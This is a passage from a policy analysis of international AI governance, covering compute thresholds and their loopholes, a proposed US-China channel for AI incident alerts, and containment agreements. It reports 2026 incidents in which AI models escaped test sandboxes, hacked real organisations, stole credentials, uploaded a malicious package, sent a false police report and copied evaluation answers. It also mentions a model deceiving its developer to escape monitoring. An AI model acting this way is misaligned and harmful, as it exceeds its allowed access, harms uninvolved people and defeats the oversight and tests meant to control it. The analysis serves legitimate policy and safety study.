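These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can look for later models that match an earlier one with less computation, or compare models from different years trained with equal amounts. MIRI takes the first approach, using the most efficient model at each date, and calls the result "catch-up" progress. This rate is more relevant to an agreement meant to keep a known dangerous capability out of reach, because it includes gains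 from better data and from training on other models' outputs. But it rests on very few models, and Epoch AI notes that fitting lines to such small samples has occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. The statistical alternatives have problems too, and a critic of one argued that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than it estimated.

It is also unclear whether a threshold would keep becoming outdated if states capped the size of training runs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated that developers could have found half of them even with a limit of eight H100s. This suggests that a compute cap alone would not stop algorithmic progress.

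But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many of the gains depend on scale. It compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for most of the total gain in the study. A researcher may therefore discover a method on a small cluster but need a large run to benefit from it. A cap would then slow the gains. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying the results to frontier models requires extrapolating very far.

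A fixed threshold can also cover too many runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Heim and Koessler explain that lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains burdens more and more small developers, but if regulators raise it to keep the numbers manageable, dangerous models may fall below it.

Which training runs count depends on whether the duty is to give advance notice or to limit development. Notice is mainly useful for learning about a rival's most advanced work, so its threshold can rise with the frontier. Heim and Koessler suggest setting it automatically at a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date. A limit on development has to keep a particular capability out of reach, so its threshold must fall as that capability takes less compute to achieve. The two duties should probably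 not share a threshold for long.

An agreement also has to settle who can change the threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes having a panel of experts regularly revise the limits. Rival states may find each revision as hard to agree on as the original treaty. They could instead write a default into the treaty, such as cutting the threshold to a third of its level every year unless both sides choose another figure.

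### The dispute over computation as a measure of risk

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) is the best-known criticism of these thresholds, and was published while the American order was still in force. Hooker argued that the relationship between computation and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that no government had justified setting its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26. Known harms such as toxic text and leaks of private data already occurred in much smaller models. No model then in use met the American threshold, so the rule rested on a prediction about future models, and researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

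Her evidence included small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. This is weaker evidence against measuring runs by computation than it seems, because a small model can use as much computation as a large one if it trains on more text. By the formula, 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens take the same 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP as 80 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. She argued more convincingly that better data and post-training techniques improve a model without adding much to its training computation.

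Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the purpose of thresholds. They see computation as a first filter for choosing which models a regulator should examine. Tests of the model itself should then determine which safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees that high-stakes decisions should not be based directly on computation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a mistake does little harm when the duty is only to register, because some companies merely do more paperwork than the regulator intended.

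This defence of compute thresholds works very well for advance notice but badly for a ban. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer only has to file a form under a notice rule, but has to abandon the project under a ban. The proposals for pauses and ceilings therefore rely on compute for more than Heim and Koessler defended. Their supporters argue instead that a ban must take effect before a dangerous model exists, so it cannot depend on testing the model.

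Both papers predate the first "reasoning" models, which developers train with extensive reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pre-training to be incremental, not large enough for a model to skip several generations of scaling. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks, and that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had scaled up post-training on a smaller model. These results support Hooker's doubts about training computation as a measure. They are weaker evidence against using it as a first filter, provided that the filter counts the right computation.

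### Four hard cases

*Heavy reinforcement learning.* DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, 6% short of the European threshold of 10^25. If reinforcement learning added 10%, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because later stages usually took about 1% as much computation when they wrote, so the model would stay below the threshold. A recital of the AI Act counts all computation used to improve the model before release, including the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which would put the model above the threshold.

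*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) takes a middle position. For the American order, it recommended counting fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen data, once it exceeded 15% of the original computation. Under this rule, fine-tuning at 10% would leave the model below the threshold, but fine-tuning at 20% would not. The European approach seems best for an international agreement now that developers do so much reinforcement learning. But the parties should say whether they count the computation a model uses to generate its many trial answers during reinforcement learning, since generating them doesn't directly change any weights.

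No version of the threshold will cover changes to a finished model that take little computation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training. Someone could download an open-weight model and train it for a harmful purpose without coming near any threshold.

Distillation trains a small model on a large one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computation, according to Epoch AI. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the student would need only 9 × 10^24 and fall below even the European threshold. The ratio might not hold, because DistilBERT was a small model for much simpler tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for a saving of up to tenfold. Multiplying the student's computation by ten would give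 9 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but below 10^26.

The gap matters less for notice, since a rival would already have received notice of the teacher model. It matters a great deal for limits, because once one dangerous model exists, others can copy much of its ability in training runs that no threshold covers. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note, points out that the European Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities. An international agreement would need a similar fallback.

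A company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, stop, and later continue from the saved weights with another 9 × 10^25. Each run is below the 10^26 threshold, but the model has received 1.8 × 10^26 in total. The company could also train a small model, add parameters and continue training, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20 to 76% of the computation. The simplest solution is to start every model's count at the total of the model it came from. A company that continued training another's open-weight model would then have to report the combined total, which it could do only if the original developer had published its figure.

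A developer can also get better results from a finished model by using more computation when it runs, either letting it work longer on each question or having it try many answers and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation this way usually makes up for about 100 times less in training, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^26.

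*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that performance tends to plateau as more computation is used to run a model, and that a model as capable as GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times more. It also considers adding a second, smaller threshold alongside 10^26. But a model that is harmless in one customer's hands may be dangerous in the hands of another who can afford to run it for much longer, and developers cannot report this before training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says governments may eventually have to monitor how people run models, but that if dangerous levels of use need a great deal of computation, they may be possible only on large clusters that a strict agreement would already monitor.

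### Other triggers

*Measured capability* is closer to what governments fear. Its main drawback is that it can't be measured before a run starts. Developers can test saved copies during the run, but that is too late to give the other side advance notice. Heim and Koessler also warn that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability, and that small changes in the wording of questions change the results. To check another state's results, inspectors may need access to the model itself.

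A threshold based on *cluster size* applies earliest, because it covers the chips whether or not anyone has planned a run. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the American order's threshold of 10^20 operations a second could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Rivals can therefore learn from a cluster rule how large a run a state could complete, but not whether one is under way. The rule also covers data centres that only serve customers. Barnett suggests that better methods of training across many small sites might force governments to lower the permitted cluster size or limit the memory of unmonitored clusters.

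*Spending* is also known in advance, at least as a budget. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. The cost condition protected smaller companies, but it also raised the compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a company would not have reached $100 million until about 1.4 × 10^26, and that figure would have risen as chips became cheaper. Spending would be an even worse measure in an agreement between states, because governments can subsidise chips and electricity.

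*Effective computation* is an attempt to keep a threshold from becoming outdated as training becomes more efficient. It multiplies the computation in a run by the gain in efficiency since a chosen date. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028 counts as about 10^26 in 2026 terms. An earlier draft of SB 1047 had a similar rule, covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The idea is sound, but the parties would need to agree on the rate, which experts put anywhere from 1.6-fold to 60-fold. Developers would also have to reveal how efficient their training methods were, which is a trade secret.

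| Trigger | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Yes, from the plan | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spending | Yes, from the budget | Yes | Yes |
| Effective computation | Only with an assumed efficiency | Roughly | Yes |
| Measured capability | No | On saved copies | Yes |
| Number of users | No | No | After release |

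An agreement can combine compute thresholds with capability tests if it applies them in sequence. The parties could require notice when a planned run passes a compute threshold, then tests during and after training, with stricter duties if the model does well on them. A separate capability rule could cover models below the threshold that are later found to be dangerous. The Strategic Foresight Group instead pairs its compute band with "demonstrated capabilities" well beyond earlier models. If a model had to meet both conditions, nobody would owe notice before training, because no capability could have been demonstrated yet.

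### Agreeing on how to measure

Parties can dispute even a clear numerical limit if they measure it differently. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, or the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT.

The Soviet Union could measure its explosions on site, but the Americans had to estimate their size from seismic waves at distant stations. Much of the Americans' experience came from Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carries them better, so an explosion there produced a stronger signal than an equal one in Nevada. Without a large enough correction for this difference, a legal Soviet test could appear to exceed the limit. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused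 the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the tests were consistent with the limit.

The negotiators had foreseen the difficulty, and a protocol required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of some past tests so that the other could calibrate its instruments. But this applied only after ratification, which did not come until 1990. In 1988 each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and a new protocol in 1990 gave both the right to measure larger tests on site. The two governments had also agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations.

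Governments can also disagree about how to count computation. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would be well under a limit of 10^26 FLOP if a government counted only its active parameters, but would seriously violate it if the government counted all of them. The American order counted operations on both whole and decimal numbers, while the AI Act counts only those on decimals. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an outsider who assumes the wrong format will misjudge a run's computation by about a factor of two.

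Heim and Koessler thought such details were not critical for domestic rules, since runs were growing about fourfold a year. They matter more between rivals, who may mistake a difference in method for cheating. The parties could settle the method in an annex and test it before the duties begin. Each side would calculate total compute for the same few runs, starting with a well-documented one such as Llama 3.1 405B, and then exchange records from one of its own past runs. They should also agree on a margin of error, so that a company overshooting by 2% does not cause a diplomatic crisis.

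## Incident alerts between governments

An incident alert concerns a harmful or unauthorised event that has already happened, often one that the other country can see on its own networks. A government can therefore send an alert without describing its training plans, chips or model designs, whereas advance notice of a training run reveals a company's plans.

An incident alert still reveals sensitive information. If American officials explain how an escaped agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on computers by itself) broke into a Chinese network, they also show what the model can do and which software weakness it used. But the sender gains more from an alert than from advance notice of a training run, because a government that stays silent after an accident may be blamed for a deliberate attack.

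### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were badly matched because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the channel lapsed when the US administration changed.

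Interest in an emergency channel between the U.S. and China revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic released a powerful model called Mythos to a limited group of users. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the model alarmed both governments, and that officials quietly explored new talks on the channel before Trump visited Beijing in May.

Official Chinese accounts do not support later reports on some websites that Trump and Xi signed an AI safety pact on that visit. Foreign Minister Wang Yi discussed the summit's results at length on May 15 without mentioning AI, according to the transcript in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). Four days later, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments,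 according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent likewise expected discussions within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* cited a Reuters report that the first US-China meeting on AI would be in September, with Bessent leading the American side. On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and afterwards announced the American proposal for a "notification mechanism". Sedensky notes that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

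Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that late on September 25 the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese ministry as saying it "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry kept its own.

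The leaders' remarks differed more. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, and Xi said at the White House that AI must always stay under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. On September 28 a foreign reporter suggested to Guo that the channel looked more like the narrow American approach than the broad multilateral rules China prefers. Guo answered that the United Nations should remain the main forum and that China was also willing to talk through the bilateral dialogue, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. China could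 therefore accept the channel without giving up its preference for multilateral rules.

Observers hoped for more detail when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks, with AI always under human control, but the passage does not mention the channel. The best-known result was the unwritten understanding on military decisions, and its scope is unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes an interview in which Bessent applied it first to "any military decisions" and then to a "major military operation". The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

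### What the two governments left open

Neither announcement defined "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. The announcements also did not specify who would be at each end of the line or what a government must do when it receives an alert.

Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation, have published the most detailed proposal for the channel. They define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and so endangers life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

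The words "large-scale" weaken the definition. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese power company's network and copied some passwords but damaged nothing, the event would fall outside the definition because it would not require a large response. Yet Chinese investigators could easily mistake it for preparation for war, which is a strong reason to send an alert.

Karson and Koh would also use other channels for clearly hostile incidents that investigators attribute to a state. That is sensible once someone knows the cause, but nobody may know it in the first hours. A better trigger would depend on what the sender can observe, such as an AI system under its jurisdiction entering a network in the other country without permission.

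They suggest that the State Department run the American side with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with frontier developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI services. This would pair diplomats with people who understand the systems. Bessent and He, the officials who negotiated the channel in September, mainly handle finance and trade, and there is no sign yet of who would take over from them. Many Chinese agencies could claim a role. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the science ministry, the planning commission, the industry ministry and the cyberspace regulator all supported the earlier talks.

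Under this proposal, every message would be voluntary and contain only technical facts. The two offices would not use the line to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy. They would exchange routine messages between emergencies so that their staff know each other and the procedures. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency.

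The rules for what follows an alert need more work. At a minimum, the receiver should confirm within an hour or so that a competent person has read the message. The parties should also decide whether the receiver may publish an alert or use it in court. If China could treat an American alert as a confession and demand damages, American lawyers would delay every message to check its wording. The parties could agree that an alert is not an admission of liability and leave compensation to a separate process.

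### Lines that nobody answered

The United States and China already have ways to call each other in a crisis, but these have often failed. According to Karson and Koh, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, when an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China left that line unused in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and in 2023, after a Chinese balloon flew over the United States.

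Karson and Koh favour civilian agencies partly because political disputes easily disrupt military contacts. But the hotline that failed in 1999 and 2001 connected the two leaders, so civilian control alone is unlikely to solve the problem. China may refuse calls in a crisis because silence shows displeasure, or because no official wants to speak before the leadership has decided what to say. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, but new equipment will not help much if the same officials still need permission to answer.

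Written messages avoid some of this difficulty, because the other side can read them without agreeing to talk. The Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963 was a teleprinter link over which each government wrote in its own language. The two governments set it up in response to the Cuban missile crisis the year before, when a long letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach American officials and be translated. Text gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think. The agreement covered only the equipment and left each government to decide when to use it.

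In September 1971 the two countries took on further duties under an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The owner of the weapon also had to make every effort to render it harmless. Each side would warn the other of unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or of interference with those systems, if either could create a risk of war. Urgent messages would go over the hotline.

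The word "unexplained" is especially useful for AI, because it requires a government to report an incident before it has found the cause. Similarly, just as a country must disarm the weapon, the country that hosts a runaway agent should shut it down. But governments own and guard their nuclear weapons, whereas a private company would probably own the agent and notice the accident first.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires the country responsible for an accident to notify affected states "forthwith" if it releases radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety. The country can notify them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and follow with facts such as the presumed cause, the size of the release and the weather. States adopted the convention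 five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet Union had said nothing publicly about the explosion until the evening of April 28, by which time workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a good model for the order of an AI alert, with a few certain facts first and details later. The convention also covers civilian reactors, so governments had to learn about accidents from plant operators. They could do this because nuclear plants already needed licences and had inspectors. The United States has no comparable system for AI developers. AI incidents may also be harder to trace. Swedish detectors picked up radiation from Chernobyl, so the Soviet Union could not keep the accident secret, but a hospital that finds an intruder in its computer network may not be able to tell where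 it came from.

### What companies must tell their own governments

An American alert is limited by what the company tells the federal government, and no general federal law requires companies to report AI accidents. At the state level, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025, set much shorter deadlines.

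| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |
| European code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour for serious incidents |
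| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Most other network operators | 4 hours for serious incidents |

Fifteen days is far too long for an alert meant to prevent retaliation. California's definition is also narrow, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into a foreign network without hurting anyone, the company might not have to report it to California. State officials may pass the reports they receive to the federal government, but they don't have to.

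The White House Accord of September 29 could have filled some of these gaps, but it is voluntary, so it gives Washington no legal power to demand a report within hours. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A good auditor may well discover an accident that managers would prefer to hide.

The US government is also bringing AI developers together with providers of essential services to share information about software weaknesses that advanced models find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Members of this group could learn that hospital software has a weakness, but they might not learn that a company's agents had used it in Chengdu the night before.

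China's rules require faster reporting, but they apply more clearly to the victim of an incident than to the company that caused it. Network operators must report incidents affecting networks and data, so a Chinese hospital that finds an intruder clearly has to report. It is less clear whether a Chinese laboratory must report when its agents break into someone else's network without damaging its own. Beijing has the power to demand answers once it knows which laboratory to ask. Karson and Koh note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but they consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries.

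They would open the channel anyway, since building complete domestic systems could take too long. This seems right for a voluntary channel, because a company that fears a crisis may report without being required to, and even an office with poor information can answer the other government's questions. If the two governments later made alerts compulsory, however, the United States would need a federal law. It could be short, requiring only that developers tell a named federal office within an hour or two of discovering that one of their systems had entered an outside network without permission, even if no one was hurt.

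### A hospital break-in, hour by hour

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, said in November that it was unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

In a hypothetical incident, an American company is testing AI agents on a hacking exercise. At hour 0 the agents find a badly configured server, reach the internet and enter the network of a hospital in Chengdu, which runs the same software as one of their practice targets. By hour 2 the patient records system is so slow that staff disconnect it and divert ambulances. At hour 3 the hospital reports to the Chinese authorities, who trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States. This evidence would fit an accident at an American company, an operation by an American intelligence agency, or an attack by criminals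 in a third country who had rented the same servers.

At hour 5 an engineer at the company notices the outgoing traffic. She stops the agents, cuts their connection and saves a copy of their records. At hour 6 the company calls CAISI. Staff there confirm the basic facts and pass them to the office that runs the channel. Officials may want to wait for a full explanation, but every hour of silence gives China more reason to suspect an attack. At hour 7 the office sends a short message:

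> AI agents operated by Company X, a private American developer, entered the network of a hospital in Chengdu without permission at 10:00 Beijing time today. The company stopped the agents at 15:05. We do not yet know whether they left any software or hidden access behind. We have attached a list of the internet addresses they used. We are checking whether any US government agency was involved in this test. Please keep the affected machines disconnected. A technical expert is available now, and we will write again by 22:00.

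The Americans admit in the message what they don't know, because one false assurance could discredit everything that follows. The sentence about government agencies matters most. A civilian on duty may not know about secret operations and could sincerely deny one that exists, so someone senior enough to ask the intelligence agencies and the armed forces has to approve the final denial.

At hour 9 China confirms receipt and asks whether the agents copied patient data. At hour 12 the Americans send a list of the accounts the agents used and the files they changed, a description of the software weakness that let them in, and instructions for removing any access the agents left behind. They also say what task the company had set the agents and name any other organisations the agents entered. They can leave out the model's size and training methods, since the hospital doesn't need these to recover.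 By hour 24 Chinese experts have compared the list with the hospital's own records, and the hospital has begun to reconnect its machines.

China should not believe the American claim of an accident merely because the Americans know the details, since a government that had ordered an attack would know them too. The message is persuasive only if a government is much more likely to send it after an accident than after an attack. Suppose Chinese officials initially consider the two equally likely. They expect such a message after 80% of accidents and, as a cover story, after 10% of attacks. Once they receive it, they should consider an accident eight times as likely as an attack, a probability of about 89%. If they expected the message after 80% of attacks as well, the probability would stay at 50%.

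The Americans can therefore gain trust by doing things that an attacker would be reluctant to do. Stopping the agents and removing their access ends the intrusion. Revealing the software weakness lets China and everyone else repair it, and a spy agency would lose a valuable tool by doing so. If the same agents also entered a university in Ohio and a shop in Brazil, and those victims confirm it, the hospital looks much less like a chosen target. The company's records could be forged, but it would be difficult to invent, in a few hours, thousands of entries that all matched the hospital's own.

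The hotline offers a precedent for this kind of checking. In June 1967 Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet vessels were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow did not have to rely on Johnson's word alone.

The same message would be harder to believe if it came from Beijing. If a Chinese company's agents entered a hospital in Ohio, Beijing could say a private company was responsible, but American officials know how much power the Chinese government has over its companies. They would probably want the company's records sooner and a chance to question its engineers.

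Timing matters just as much. If the Chengdu break-in happened during a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese officials might initially think an attack was nine times as likely as an accident. The message that previously raised their estimate of the probability of an accident to 89% would now raise it to only 47%. They would need more evidence when, judging by what happened in 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023, they would be least willing to answer the line.

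## Agreements on containing powerful models

Under an agreement on containment, states would promise to keep the barriers around powerful models strong enough that they seldom fail. This would reduce the need for incident alerts, which governments send after a failure.

### Isolation, weight security and release

People use the word "containment" for three protections. *Isolation* limits what a model can reach while its developer trains and tests it, for example by keeping it on a network with no internet connection. *Weight security* protects the model's weights from theft. *Release restrictions* limit who outside the developer may use or download the model.

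A state can keep a promise to prevent theft of a model's weights, contain the model's actions, or restrict its release, and still fail badly on the other two. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 2-terabyte file. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over an ordinary fast connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the data centre capped outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte a second, copying it would take about 23 days, and the guards would have a fair chance of noticing. The cap would hardly slow down an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers, because the agent needs to send very little data. A test network with no outside connection would stop the agent, but not an employee who carries the weights out on a disk. A company that prevents theft and contains the agent can still publish the weights itself.

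Governments have sometimes restricted only the release of a model. Export controls, for example, limit who may obtain a model but not how its developer tests it. In *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, executives from the United States and allied countries asked the US government to lift export-control directives on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos.

Rival states also have different interests in each protection. Isolation is the easiest to agree on, because it protects outsiders in both countries and reveals little about how to build a model. Weight security is harder to agree on, since each government may suspect the other of being the most likely thief, and a detailed description of the security measures would help a thief. Both governments do want to keep weights from criminals and terrorists, which was the purpose of the "protocol" Bessent described in May. Release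 restrictions would constrain China's developers the most, because they publish so many of their leading models.

### The incidents of 2026

Most of the accidents that brought containment to governments' attention happened while developers were testing how well their models could hack. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and tools, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. Fortune (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable, unreleased research system.

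The models were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. They also hacked other companies and compromised the data of a customer of yet another company. Nobody had told them to do any of this. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* describes a swarm of more than 1,200 agents breaking out.

The news led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reported that a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator had left the models with internet access. The models stole login credentials, and one of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. According to InfoCom (2026), a Greek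 technology site, the package reached 15 systems before it was removed, and two of the affected companies learned of the break-ins from Anthropic.

Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company after a similar testing error. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (2026) reports that Google has also confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test of its cyber capabilities. In a milder case in China, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got past a test environment's restrictions and copied the answers to an evaluation from a public website, according to InfoCom.

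Government testers had trouble too. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest evaluations, then announced on October 1 in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work.

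The known damage in these cases was limited, but it is worrying that they were discovered so slowly. Anthropic found three cases in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, so nobody would have found them by checking a small sample. At the same rate, a developer that did a million runs would have about 21. The rate elsewhere could be much higher or lower, because it depends on how often someone leaves a connection open. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* reports that in another test, an Anthropic model sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police, and that the company noticed two months later.

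### The scientists' letter

On October 13, more than 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter about these failures. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind current AI. The letter had 406 signatories the next day and 499 by October 19.

The letter makes three recommendations, which dpa-AFX prints in full:

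- Organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should immediately adopt high-assurance containment, and should "initially default to air gapping" these models, which means disconnecting them from the internet.
- An international body should set standards for alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and for containment methods that allow more outside access than an air gap does. It should also record containment failures.
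- Organisations must report security incidents involving containment failure to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

The air gap is therefore a temporary measure, and the body's main technical job would be to work out when a model can safely have a network connection. InfoCom adds that the signatories want developers of connected models to weigh each permission against their own limited ability to predict what the model will do with it.

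According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the scientists also want independent oversight and consider voluntary commitments by companies insufficient. But the three recommendations describe a body that writes standards and keeps records, and they do not mention inspections or penalties. The headline of BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) therefore overstates the recommendations.

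The registry may be the easiest part for rivals to accept. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the letter, compared it to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. He added that countries can cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations, according to Arab48 (2026). A registry entry can wait until engineers have understood the failure and repaired the weakness, whereas an alert between governments has to arrive within hours.

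The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already runs a public monitor that classifies AI incidents from news articles. *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) is its entry on the escapes by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot. But journalists cannot report an accident that only the developer knows about, and they rarely get the technical details that would help another laboratory avoid a similar one. Requiring developers to report accidents would fill both gaps.

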